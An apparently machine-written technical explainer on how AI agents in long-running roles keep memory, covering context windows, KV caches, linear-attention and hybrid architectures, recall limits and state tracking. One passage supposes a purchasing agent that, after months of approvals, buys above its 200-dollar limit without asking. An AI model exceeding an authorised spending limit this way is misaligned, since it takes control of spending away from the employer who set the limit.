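# Persistent memory in AI systems and their fitness for sustained roles

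## Deciding what must persist in a role, and where it can be kept

A sustained role is an open-ended job, with duties, permissions and a history, that one AI system holds for weeks or months. Examples include keeping a small shop in stock, purchasing for an office, maintaining a company's software and acting as someone's companion. Most systems now in such jobs are agents that run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a given text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model only produces text. The software around it, which developers call the harness, supplies the model's input, carries out the actions specified in its output (such as sending an email or querying a database) and stores the results.

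A role differs from a single task because nobody can say in advance when it will be finished, and from a chat because no person is there to supply missing context at every step. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, contrasts scientists who manage an agent step by step in conversation with those who set a high-level objective and leave agents to work for days. Even a project of several days has a goal that ends it, but a purchasing clerk's job does not. Much of that job is waiting. Cloudflare, which hosts such systems, says in its *Long-running agents* documentation that human approval usually takes hours to days and a scheduled wake-up can be months away. It describes the agent as existing continuously but running intermittently. The work therefore falls into sessions, each one continuous transcript of messages and tool calls. An episode covers the whole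 job from start to end, across however many sessions it takes, and whatever the agent learned in a March session has to reach the June session somehow.

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, a test in which language models run a simulated vending machine, ask why capable models have not yet become digital co-workers. They cite a speculation by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the missing piece is long-term coherence, the ability to keep acting sensibly towards the same goal over a long episode. Schulman was more guarded in the source they cite, Dwarkesh Patel's interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* of May 2024. It was Patel who suggested that models were already about as smart as the smartest people token by token, and were held back because they lost track of what they were doing after five minutes. Schulman said that better performance on long tasks "might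 go quite far", but he also expected other deficits and doubted that a little more coherence would be enough. He mentioned that models struggled to think hard and to attend to what users asked. Agents can now work for much longer than five minutes, but Schulman's later remark that a system can do something with many steps only if its learning and memory update during the task holds up better.

### Facts, the current situation and the role itself

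Suppose an agent buys supplies for an office for six months. In its first week, a supplier gives it an account number that it must quote with every order. The agent has paid for printer paper that has not yet arrived. The office manager has told it to spend no more than 200 dollars without her approval.

The account number is a fact, and keeping it requires recall, the exact retrieval of a particular earlier item. The number never changes, may go unused for weeks, and is useless if one digit is wrong. People write such items down. The human whom Backlund and Petersson used as a comparison noted suppliers' email addresses and account numbers on a scratchpad. When recall fails, somebody soon notices because the supplier rejects the order.

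The undelivered paper belongs to the current situation, which the agent has to piece together from the order confirmation, the payment, perhaps a note about a delay, and the absence of a delivery notice. Each new event can make an earlier description false, so an agent can recall the confirmation email perfectly and still be wrong about what is in the cupboard. Keeping an up-to-date picture of a situation that changes step by step is called state tracking. The vending-machine agents often got it wrong by treating goods as delivered once the expected date came. Such an error can go unnoticed for some time, and the office may run out of paper or pay for it twice.

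The spending limit is part of the role, along with the agent's other duties and its manner of dealing with people. The agent needs to remember the limit even when nothing in front of it mentions one, as when a colleague emails asking for a 340-dollar chair by Friday. The limit should also stay the same until someone with the authority to change it does so, however much other history accumulates. To apply the limit, the agent must remember more than the figure. Two 150-dollar orders to the same supplier on one afternoon are each under the limit, but the agent needs a record of the first to recognize that it has in effect spent 300 dollars.

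An agent can meet one of these requirements and fail another, so a deployer has to check each of them. Quoting the account number correctly every time is no evidence of how an agent will treat the missing paper or the chair.

### Four places to keep it

An AI system can hold information in its weights, in its context window, in a recurrent state or in external memory.

| Place | Who can read it | How large it can grow | When its contents disappear |
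|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model, by running; people cannot look up an entry | Not at all once the developer has chosen the model's size | When the model goes out of service, or further training overwrites them |
| Context window, with its KV cache | The model; people can read the text but not the cache | Up to the model's limit, now 1 million tokens for several models | When the session ends, or when text drops out of the window |
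| Recurrent state | Only the model that produced it | Not at all | Gradually, as new input overwrites it; completely at the end of a session, unless the harness saves it |
| External memory | Staff, auditors and other software; the model only when the harness supplies it | As far as storage allows | When someone deletes or overwrites it, or storage fails |

The weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that training adjusts. In an ordinary deployment they then stay the same for every user. They give the purchasing agent the abilities it has on its first day, such as reading an invoice or writing a polite letter. They also shape part of its manner, because developers follow training on web text with a second round aimed at the narrower persona of a helpful assistant. They do not contain this office's account number, and the operator could put it there only by training the model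 further. Schulman told Patel in 2024 that people had not put much effort into methods between large-scale training, which produces one snapshot for everybody, and learning from the text of a session, which is lost when the session ends. He thought the rapid growth of context windows had reduced the incentive to develop such methods.

Weights can also go out of service in the middle of a job. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired and Claude Opus 4.5 as deprecated on the platforms Anthropic runs, and warns that all requests to a retired model fail. Anyone planning a role that will last many months should allow for a change of model.

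The context window is the text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account when it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory, as distinct from the data the model was trained on. The newest Claude models take 1 million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. A million tokens is therefore roughly 2,500 pages, but a role can still outgrow that. If the purchasing agent's emails, order forms and database results come to 10,000 tokens a working day, they will total 1.3 million after six months, or about 130 working days. When the window is full, generation stops, unless the harness has already shortened the text. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest text first, which here would be the first week's messages, including the account number.

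Most current language models are transformers, which process their context window through attention. For each token, every layer computes a key (a list of numbers used for matching) and a value (a list of numbers that carries content). To produce the next token, each layer compares a query, computed from the latest token, with all the keys and mixes the values according to how well their keys match the query. The server stores the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows by the same amount with every token. In a model with 80 layers, eight key-value pairs per layer for each token, 128 numbers in each key and value, and two bytes per number, one token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, and 100,000 tokens take about 33 gigabytes. The weights and the text determine everything in the cache, so if the server discards it, the model can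 rebuild it by processing the text again. Rebuilding takes time and computation but loses no information.

A model with a recurrent state keeps a fixed-size set of numbers, which it updates at each token and uses in place of the full history. The state can hold many particulars, but its capacity is finite, so new input can overwrite older details. An auditor cannot read the spending limit from these numbers. A harness can save the state to disk and load it again later, but only into the model that produced it, so the state would not survive that model's retirement.

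External memory consists of notes, files and databases outside the model, which the model reads and writes through the harness. People can inspect and correct it, and a successor model can take it over. Its weakness is that a stored record, such as an account number, has no effect on the model by itself. AI Engineer's *Agent Memory*, a guide for developers, explains that an application must first retrieve the record and include it in the model's input.

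Information kept outside the model can still be lost if it exists only in the memory of the harness, which is itself a running program. On Cloudflare's platform, data in the agent's database survives a restart, but ordinary program variables, running timers and half-finished web requests do not. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that keeps the session log separate from the harness for this reason. When a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

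### What a model has at the start of a session

When an operator reaches a model through a provider's interface, each new session normally starts with the same weights as the last and no recurrent state left over from it. Anthropic describes its interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless" in its documentation. The model gets back a transcript, so if it had a recurrent state on Monday, it could recover that state on Tuesday only by rereading Monday's transcript. For long jobs, Anthropic wrote in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat, this means that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Developers add persistence themselves, and in May 2026 Anthropic ran a workshop on how to do it, *Agents that remember* (2026).

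Both providers can also store the conversation themselves. Anthropic's message threads, still in beta, spare the developer from resending old messages, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request, which is too soon for an agent waiting for a delivery. OpenAI's conversation objects last much longer. They hold messages, tool calls and tool outputs, and a developer can return to them across sessions, devices or jobs. In the terms used above, they are external memory that the provider puts back into the context window, where the model still has to process it. When a developer chains responses together, OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens as input again.

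The role reaches the model the same way. A developer writes standing instructions, such as the 200-dollar limit, into a system prompt that accompanies every request. With newer Claude models, the developer can also add a system message partway through a conversation, for instance to raise the limit to 300 dollars, and it has the same authority as the system prompt. If the harness omits the limit, the assistant will still be polite, because its politeness comes from the weights, but it will have no spending limit.

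Whoever assembles the transcript therefore decides what record the agent has of earlier events. Anthropic points out that the earlier assistant messages in a request need not have come from Claude, since developers may write them. If a faulty harness inserted a message in which the agent reported the manager's approval for the chair, the model would have no record of its own to check it against. The model's reasoning may not carry over between turns either. Anthropic's guide to context windows describes a form of extended thinking in which the interface removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the history, whereas OpenAI has a setting that keeps it for some models. A purchasing agent that chose a supplier for a reason it never wrote into a message may be unable to give that reason a week later.

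The phrase "long-episode conditioning" has no settled meaning. Here it means the influence of an episode's long history on what the model does next. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token based on the tokens before it, so in a narrow sense every word of the history conditions the output, but the effects that matter in a role are larger. After months of records, the agent may learn to order early from a supplier who delivers late, which its employer would want. But if the manager has approved every request above 200 dollars for five months, the agent may also become more likely to make such a purchase without asking, even though the limit is still in its instructions. The history can influence the model through text in the window, notes that the harness copies back into it, or a recurrent state. Text makes this influence easier to investigate, because someone can remove a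 month of approvals from the transcript, run the model again and see whether it now asks first. With a recurrent state, the investigator can't remove the month directly and would have to recompute the state from an edited transcript, which is possible only if someone has kept the original.

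## Choosing an architecture by how much it can remember

A purchasing agent may get a digit of its supplier's account number wrong even when the number is in the transcript. This can be partly due to how the model's layers look up earlier text. A transformer keeps a separate entry for every token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Linear attention, which sums the past into a matrix of fixed size, needs far less memory but can blur one entry into another. Several recent open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, combine the two.

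### How attention looks up the past

In full attention, which researchers also call softmax attention, each layer scores the match between the current query q and a stored key by their dot product, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. The layer raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which produces weights that add up to 1 for mixing the values:

output = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_t v_t, where w_i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j)

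The exponential magnifies differences between scores, so the layer can put nearly all its weight on one entry among thousands. But it has to keep every entry, because any of them might match a later query.

Linear attention drops the exponential and uses the scores themselves as weights. The layer can then add up the past before it knows the query. It keeps a matrix S, adds to it at each token, and multiplies it by the query to read it:

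S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T

output = S_t q_t

The matrix v_t k_t^T contains every product of a number in the value with a number in the key. S is the same size after ten tokens as after ten million.

Adding everything into one matrix causes interference. Suppose a layer has stored the value 10 under key k1, 6 under k2 and 4 under k3. (Real values are lists of numbers, but single numbers show the effect.) The keys k1 and k2 have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles), and k3 = (k1 + k2)/√2 lies halfway between them. Reading k1 returns v1 + v3/√2 = 10 + 2.83 = 12.83 instead of 10. The entry under k2 adds nothing because the dot product of k2 and k1 is zero, but the entry under k3 adds the extra 2.83. A matrix with 128 columns allows at most 128 mutually orthogonal keys, so some overlap is unavoidable in a long history.

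Full attention handles the same three entries better. If the query is 20 times k1, the scores are 20, 0 and 14.14, and the exponential puts 99.7 percent of the weight on the first entry. The layer returns about 9.98. A longer query would not help linear attention, because it multiplies the right answer and the leak by the same factor.

Plain linear attention also has trouble with revisions. Suppose the office manager raises the agent's spending limit from 200 to 300 dollars, and a layer writes both figures under the same key. A read returns their sum, 500. The delta rule avoids this by first reading what the matrix already returns for the key and then writing only the difference:

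S_t = S_(t-1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t-1) k_t) k_t^T

The model computes β_t from the current token. This number, normally between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference to write. With β_t = 1 and a key of length 1, the matrix now returns 300. Full attention would weight two entries with identical keys equally and return their average, 250. It needs something to distinguish the entries, such as their positions or the words around them.

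The delta rule keeps the newest entry accurate but can make older ones less accurate. In the example with three keys, the matrix returns (10 + 6)/√2 = 11.31 for k3 before the third write. The rule subtracts 7.31 to get 4, and a read of k1 then returns 4.83, which is further from the stored value of 10 than the 12.83 that plain linear attention returns.

With gating, the layer multiplies the old matrix by a number α_t between 0 and 1 before each write, so old entries fade and make room for new ones. If α_t stays at 0.99, an entry keeps 37 percent of its strength after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. The purchasing agent processes 10,000 tokens a working day, so α_t has to average about 0.99993 for an entry to keep half its strength until the next day.

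Gated DeltaNet, the form in Qwen3.5, combines gating with the delta rule. Deng, Winje and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Attention Search Linear*, write it as follows, where I is the identity matrix:

S_t = α_t S_(t-1) (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T

Moonshot AI's variant, Kimi Delta Attention, replaces the single α_t with a separate fading rate for each dimension of the key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that this lets the layer preserve some features while quickly forgetting others. State-space models such as Mamba come from a different line of research but update a fixed-size state in much the same way.

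### What the memory costs

A 60-layer version of the 80-layer transformer described earlier, at two bytes per number, needs a KV cache of 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 245,760 bytes per token, or about 246 GB for a single conversation of one million tokens. If every layer instead used linear attention with 32 heads (units that work in parallel), each holding a 128 × 128 matrix, the state would take 60 × 32 × 128 × 128 × 2 = 62,914,560 bytes, or about 63 MB, for a conversation of any length. The KV cache reaches that size after 256 tokens.

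A hybrid model, which interleaves recurrent or linear-attention layers with some full-attention layers, falls in between. The table compares four versions of the 60-layer model under the same assumptions.

| Layers that use full attention | Memory at 10,000 tokens | At 100,000 tokens | At 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 60 | 2.5 GB | 24.6 GB | 246 GB |
| 15 of 60 | 0.66 GB | 6.2 GB | 61.5 GB |
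| 6 of 60 | 0.30 GB | 2.5 GB | 24.6 GB |
| None | 0.06 GB | 0.06 GB | 0.06 GB |

At a million tokens, the remaining full-attention layers account for almost all of a hybrid's memory use. Converting three quarters of the layers therefore saves about three quarters of the memory, but memory use still grows with every token. The saving can determine whether a job runs at all. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) timed Qwen3, a transformer, against a hybrid they had made from it. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 ran out of GPU memory at one million tokens.

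### How much a fixed-size state can recall

Researchers established by 2024 that models with fixed-size states are weak at recall. As Zeng, Feng and Chen recount in *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), Jelassi and colleagues found that recurrent models struggle to copy text and retrieve associations, and Waleffe and colleagues showed that adding a small fraction of full-attention layers can close much of the gap. In 2026, researchers quantified the limit and questioned whether the size of the state is what causes it.

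Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how large a state has to be. They used a standard test in which a model reads pairs such as A 6, B 3, C 7 and must answer 3 when B comes up again. By removing components from Mamba models, they isolated the part that performs recall and found that it works like a hash function. It compresses the code for each token into a shorter vector. The vectors of different tokens are only nearly orthogonal, so every stored pair other than the right one leaves a small residue in the answer, like the 2.83 in the example above.

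In a typical context these residues have mixed signs and largely cancel. The state then has to grow in proportion to the number of facts and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A matching lower bound shows that no design with a fixed-size memory can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In an unlucky context the residues all have the same sign and add up, and the construction that guarantees exact recall needs a state that grows with the square of the number of facts. That difference matters to an operator who needs an account number to be right every time. The proofs cover a simplified model made only of linear operations, and the researchers had to add an empirical constant to fit the results of full Mamba models.

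Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found a similar law in linear attention and measured the constant. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a layer retrieved about one association for every 32 numbers in its state. Models with the same state size but very different parameter counts did about equally well. With a vocabulary four times larger, each association took 36 numbers, which is 12.5 percent more, compared with the increase of about 15 percent that the logarithmic law predicts.

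They then tested the prediction on a single layer with the same state size as a layer in their language models. Given 4,096 pairs in a context of about 16,000 tokens, a layer with the delta rule retrieved 3,442 and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018. Copying random tokens gave a similar rate, about one token for every 30 numbers in the state.

At these rates, one layer of the 60-layer model above, with a state of 32 × 128 × 128 = 524,288 numbers, can hold roughly 17,500 tokens of verbatim text. That is less than two working days of the purchasing agent's emails and order forms. The model has 60 such layers, but the estimate comes from single layers that had learned only to copy, and every layer in a language model has other work to do as well. A state like this can't hold a six-month transcript of 1.3 million tokens word for word with any safety margin.

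Finer control over forgetting did not help in the copying test. When single layers had to reproduce 4,096 random tokens, plain linear attention got 91 percent right and Kimi Delta Attention, with a state of the same size, got 49 percent. Lindqvist and Orvieto traced the loss to key dimensions in which the layer never learned to stop its memory from fading. Yet in complete language models, Kimi Delta Attention had the best overall recall of the four linear designs they compared. Forgetting is useful for ordinary text but not for a list of random tokens, and a role contains both sorts of material.

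### Capacity that training leaves unused

The same researchers trained language models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text, one with full attention and four with different linear designs. The linear models predicted most tokens about as well as the full-attention model. They fell behind when a rare pair of tokens appeared for a second time, where a model could complete the pair by looking back at the first. The gap was largest when the earlier mention was at least 512 tokens away and the preceding token was the same in both places. A supplier's account number, quoted again weeks later after the same words, is an extreme case.

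To find out whether the state was too small, Lindqvist and Orvieto had two of the models copy a passage they had just read, supplying the correct earlier tokens at each step. At 2,048 tokens, the full-attention model got 95.4 percent of tokens right and the delta-rule model 56 percent. At 4,096 tokens, the delta-rule model got about 50 percent, roughly its score when it guessed from the wording without having seen the passage. Fine-tuning (further training) on copying raised its score at that length to 99.8 percent without enlarging the state. It also degraded more gently at lengths beyond its training, scoring 62 percent at 16,384 tokens, while the fine-tuned full-attention model fell to 3 percent at 8,192.

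So ordinary training had left some of the state's capacity unused. This is probably because repeated rare pairs made up only 1.7 percent of the tokens in the web text, which put little pressure on the model to learn recall. The copying drill was not a remedy by itself, because it cut the model's accuracy at predicting unseen text from 49.4 to 22.4 percent.

A milder method worked better. During the last fifth of training, the researchers repeated some sentences within a text and gave extra weight to tokens that distant context helped to predict. This raised the linear models' average accuracy at extracting facts from documents by 18.5 percentage points but slightly worsened their general language modeling. When the researchers used the method throughout training, the Kimi Delta Attention model reached 48.9 percent, compared with 52.1 percent for a full-attention model with standard training.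 The method narrows the gap with conventionally trained full-attention models, but it improves full-attention models too, so these results don't show that the two architectures are equal.

The phrasing of the question greatly affected the results of these tests. In one test, the researchers replaced the answer in a document with a different one and checked whether the model gave the replacement. With the original question, the full-attention model did so in 16.4 percent of cases and Kimi Delta Attention in 14.4 percent, which makes them look equally good. When the prompt instead repeated the four words that came just before the answer in the document, the figures rose to 73.8 and 60.3 percent. These are small models without the training that turns a language model into an assistant, so the absolute figures do not carry over to a deployed agent. The comparison still suggests testing an agent's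 recall with questions in the words of the original record and in the words staff would use, because either version alone can give the wrong impression of an architecture.

### Hybrids and their ratios

Most developers who use linear attention in large models keep some full-attention layers for exact retrieval. *Kimi Linear*, the 2025 paper in which Moonshot AI introduced Kimi Delta Attention, describes a model with three linear layers for each full-attention layer. Qwen3.5 has the same ratio with Gated DeltaNet, so its 27-billion-parameter version has 48 linear and 16 full-attention layers. The IBM Granite 4.0-H models that Zeng and colleagues examined use full attention in only four of their 40 layers and Mamba-2, a state-space design, in the other 36. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H is also a hybrid.

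Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, belongs to the same family. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of gated multi-head latent attention, a form of full attention that stores compressed keys and values. The memory this saves can be estimated from the configuration published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm. The 24 full-attention layers each store about 512 numbers per token, so at two bytes per number they need roughly 25 GB in total for a million tokens. The other 69 layers need about 0.2 GB in total, regardless of context length. If all 93 layers used the compressed full attention, they would need about 95 GB for a million tokens.

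Linear and full-attention layers do different parts of retrieval. Zeng and colleagues gave several hybrids a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, they cut the network off after successive layers and found that retrieval stayed at chance level until they included layer 19, a full-attention layer. They then took the output of the linear layers just before it, from a prompt that asked about one key, and inserted it into a prompt that asked about another. The model answered the first prompt's question in 99 percent of cases. The linear layers had identified which key to look up, and the full-attention layer had retrieved its value. Removing the earliest block of linear layers cut accuracy to 1 percent, even with every full-attention layer in place. Exact lookup therefore depends on both kinds of layer, at least for lists this short.

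Fixed ratios treat every token alike, although an account number should be stored more carefully than a polite sign-off. Deng and colleagues propose making the choice within each layer. Their model divides the text into blocks and scores each one to determine whether its tokens go into a KV cache or into the fixed-size state. This is difficult in a long-running role because the model has to choose as soon as the block arrives. A line in a supplier's first email may matter four months later without anything in the email showing that it will, and once a block has gone into the state, the layer can't go back and store it exactly.

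Some developers have moved towards a different compromise, sparse attention, in which each query attends to only some of the earlier tokens. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used linear attention in MiniMax-01 and returned to full attention in M2. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the later M3 as a sparse-attention hybrid. Moonshot AI combined linear and sparse attention in K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the model keeps all 69 linear layers but replaces the 24 full-attention layers with sparse ones, in which a learned index picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query.

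Sparse and linear attention can both fail to find the account number, but for different reasons. With sparse attention, the entry remains intact in the cache, so the index may select it at the next step even after missing it at this one. Linear attention keeps no separate copy of the entry to retrieve later.

### Converting a transformer, and what later training can undo

Training a large hybrid from scratch is expensive, so many research groups convert an existing transformer instead. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen3. For each attention layer, they trained a recurrent layer to imitate its output. They then swapped in one recurrent layer at a time and measured how much recall suffered compared with common-sense reasoning. They kept full attention in the quarter of the layers where the swap hurt recall most relative to reasoning. The procedure used 2.3 billion tokens of training text,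 less than 0.01 percent of Qwen3's original training data.

Scoring layers one at a time is an unreliable way to choose which should keep full attention, because two layers may do the same job and a model can then lose either but not both. There are about 10.5 million ways to choose eight full-attention layers in a 32-layer model, too many to test. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, give each layer an adjustable mixture of full and linear attention and optimize all the mixtures together on documents with hidden passkeys. Because the choice of layers affects recall, two converted models with the same ratio of full-attention to linear-attention layers may differ considerably in what they recall. The ratio on a model card is therefore weak evidence of what a hybrid will remember.

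Further training can also severely damage a converted model's recall. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several converted hybrids on worked solutions to mathematics problems, a common way to improve a model's reasoning. They tested recall with needle-in-a-haystack tasks, in which a model must find a short item hidden in a long text. On one such task at 256,000 tokens, the accuracy of HypeNet-9B, built with Chen and colleagues' method, dropped from 67.2 to 9.4 percent, while its reasoning improved.

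The damage occurred in the full-attention layers. In a worked solution, each step depends mostly on the step before it, so training strengthens connections between nearby tokens and does little to maintain distant ones. The matrices that produce queries and keys come to favour nearby tokens, and a hybrid has only a few layers that can look up distant ones. Zhou and colleagues repaired the models by restoring only those matrices from the version before fine-tuning. On a harder task at the same length, this raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned HypeNet-5B from 65.4 to 76.4 percent and kept most of the gain in reasoning.

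The study covers converted models of up to nine billion parameters, and a large hybrid trained from scratch might be more robust. But a company that fine-tunes an open hybrid on its order forms and email templates would also be training on mostly short-range patterns. After fine-tuning, it should measure recall again over the full length of its transcripts, even if the model improves on every other test.

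### Memory that learns while it reads

Each delta rule update is one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The matrix S predicts a value from a key, and the prediction error is v_t − S_(t-1) k_t. The loss is half the squared error, and β_t is the learning rate.

Test-time training and Titans, an architecture from Google, replace the matrix with a small neural network and adjust its weights while the model reads. Nested learning, a related approach, treats a model as a set of components that learn at different speeds, so some change every few tokens and others only rarely.

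A network can hold combinations of entries that no matrix can. In the earlier example, a matrix that returns 10 for k1 and 6 for k2 must return 11.31 for k3, because k3 is a weighted sum of the other two keys. A network with a nonlinear layer could learn to return 10, 6 and 4 for the three keys. But it still has a fixed number of weights, so the general form of Koren and colleagues' lower bound applies to it too. Beyond some number of unrelated facts, it must start to lose them. A fair comparison with linear attention would give both memories the same number of stored values, since state size largely determined recall in Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments.

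Weights of this kind have the same drawbacks as a recurrent state for the operator of a sustained role. The harness has to save them between sessions, and nobody can read or delete an individual entry.

### Lower cost or greater ability

Developers often present hybrids as both more efficient and more capable. The memory savings can be calculated, but the evidence for greater capability is less direct. The Kimi Linear paper reports that its 3:1 hybrid outperformed full attention on both short and long texts after each had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Because the training was matched, the result compares the architectures themselves, although the hybrid's own developers ran the test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the announcement of K3, claims a roughly 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over the previous model, K2. That figure combines the effects of several changes, including a new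 arrangement of expert networks and better training data, so the contribution of linear attention can't be separated out.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the hybrids' gain has little to do with a recurrent state. They trained models of 376 million to 1 billion parameters on texts of 4,000 tokens, and the hybrids predicted text better than a conventional full-attention model. So did a model with full attention in every layer but position information in only some of them. Mixing layers that use position with layers that ignore it seems to help by itself. The linear hybrids did better than hybrids with a short attention window at the lengths they were trained on, but worse at greater lengths, so a result at 32,000 tokens does not show how a model will perform in a role whose transcript runs to 500,000.

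The savings matter most for an agent that spends much of its time waiting. A provider pausing a million-token conversation over a weekend would have to store 246 GB for the 60-layer transformer, 61.5 GB for the 3:1 hybrid or 63 MB for the purely linear model, or reprocess the whole text on Monday. Moonshot AI charges $3 per million input tokens for K3 when it has to process the text, but only $0.30 when its servers still have the processed text cached. A request with a 500,000-token history therefore costs $0.15 with the cache and $1.50 without it, before any output.

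Linear layers complicate this caching. If two requests share only the first half of a transcript, a server can cut a KV cache at that point and reuse the first part. A recurrent state mixes both halves, so the server can reuse the shared half only if it saved a copy of the state at that point. Moonshot AI acknowledges that Kimi Delta Attention poses new problems for conventional caching and wrote additional software to handle them.

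K3 also needs a harness that sends all of its earlier reasoning back to it. Moonshot AI trained K3 with its earlier reasoning left in the transcript, and warns that its output may become highly unstable if any of that reasoning is missing or if K3 takes over a session that another model began. An operator who wants to move a purchasing agent to K3 halfway through the year should therefore start a new session and provide the open orders, account number and spending limit as written records.

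## Choosing an architecture by how well it tracks a changing situation

The strongest case for recurrence is state tracking, which the purchasing agent needs to know what is in the cupboard today. A recurrent model can store the current state and update it with each event, whereas a transformer keeps the record of events and has to work out the current state from it. Theory supports part of this case, but several common recurrent layers have the same weakness as transformers, and the experiments comparing architectures on agent work are small.

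### Five boxes on five shelves

Let s_t be the situation after event number t, and x_t the event itself. State tracking means applying an update rule f again and again:

s_t = f(s_(t-1), x_t)

For a stock count, f is addition. A delivery of ten boxes and a withdrawal of three leave the same total in either order, so a model can add up all the events at once. The problem is harder when order matters.

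Suppose boxes A to E stand on shelves 1 to 5. A storekeeper swaps the boxes on shelves 1 and 3, then those on 3 and 5, then those on 2 and 4. The row changes from A B C D E to C B A D E, then to C B E D A, and finally to C D E B A. Box E is now on shelf 3, but it would be on shelf 1 if the storekeeper had made the first two swaps in the opposite order.

Following the boxes takes very little memory. Five boxes have only 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits are enough to store the current one, however many swaps there have been. Recalling thousands of account numbers takes a large state, but a model following the boxes can have far more state than it needs and still lose track, because the difficulty lies in computing each new arrangement from the previous one.

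*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that following a chess game, running a program and keeping track of who holds what in a story all involve the same problem. The way events are written down can change how hard they are to track. Chess moves are hard to follow when they give only the starting and finishing squares, but may be easier in standard notation, which also names the piece. An office can likewise spare the agent most of the computation by keeping a stock log that gives the new balance after every movement.

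### Why a transformer can run out of layers

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that the design of a transformer is poorly suited to this kind of updating. At any token, a layer can use only what lower layers computed for that token and earlier ones. If layer 1 works out the arrangement after the first swap, the second update needs that result, so it can happen no lower than layer 2, and the third no lower than layer 3. An 80-layer model that worked this way would run out of layers after 80 swaps, or sooner if each update took several layers.

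In a transformer, a conclusion reached in layer 40 is available only from layer 41 upwards, even thousands of tokens later, so the lower layers process each new token without it. This limit applies even to short texts. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times on each token, have more depth to use up, but each update still moves the state upwards.

Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation about a man called Fred, who takes a day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When they asked what he should wear on his feet, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice for a river bank. When they then asked whether he would find an ATM at this bank, it said this was highly likely, without acknowledging that it had changed its interpretation. An earlier study by Lepori and colleagues suggests how this happens. In Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model, the lower layers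 represented "bank" as a mixture of both meanings, and the representation settled on the river only deep in the network. The lower layers therefore processed the later question about an ATM without access to the settled meaning. Mozer and colleagues note that Gemini sometimes answered correctly and that newer, more powerful models make this error much less often.

Their other example, a number-guessing game, is weaker evidence for the depth argument. They asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number between 1 and 100 and respond to guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. To stay consistent, a player only has to compare each guess with the limits set by earlier answers, and those limits don't depend on the order of the guesses. Three guesses can't have used up the model's layers. Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 in its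 written reasoning, then answered "lower" when the player guessed 42. The number was in its input text, so it failed to use a fact it could have looked up. Both games show unreliable tracking, but a lack of depth doesn't explain them.

### Recurrence with the same limit

A recurrent layer passes its state directly from one token to the next, so the state does not have to move up to a higher layer. Even so, Merrill and colleagues proved that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, some of the best-known recurrent designs cannot track the boxes.

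They studied state-space models, whose layers update a state h as follows:

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

In S4, an early state-space model, the matrix A is the same for every token. In Mamba, A depends on the token but is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state separately. Both restrictions allow the states for a whole text to be computed together instead of one after another, which makes these models quick to train but also limits what they can compute. A computation that takes a fixed number of parallel stages, however long the text, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Transformers are confined to the same class. If the conjecture is right, the five-box problem lies outside TC⁰, and no transformer, S4 or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can follow the boxes through swap sequences of every length.

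Multiplication gives some intuition for this. When each update multiplies every number in the state separately, the combined factor of several updates is the same in any order, whereas the result of several swaps depends on their order.

Merrill and colleagues also trained small models on three tasks with 60 possible states each. One was addition modulo 60 (counting that returns to zero after 59), where the order of events does not matter. Order matters in the other two tasks, including the hardest, which covered the rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. A conventional recurrent network with one layer learned all three tasks at every length tested. On the two order-dependent tasks, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew longer, but S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer and often needed fewer. They may therefore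 track changes somewhat better in practice, despite having the same theoretical limit.

### Updates that can follow the boxes

A light switch shows what is missing from these designs. Someone flips it repeatedly, and the model has to report whether it is on. A single number h can keep track with this update:

h_t = a_t h_(t-1) + b_t

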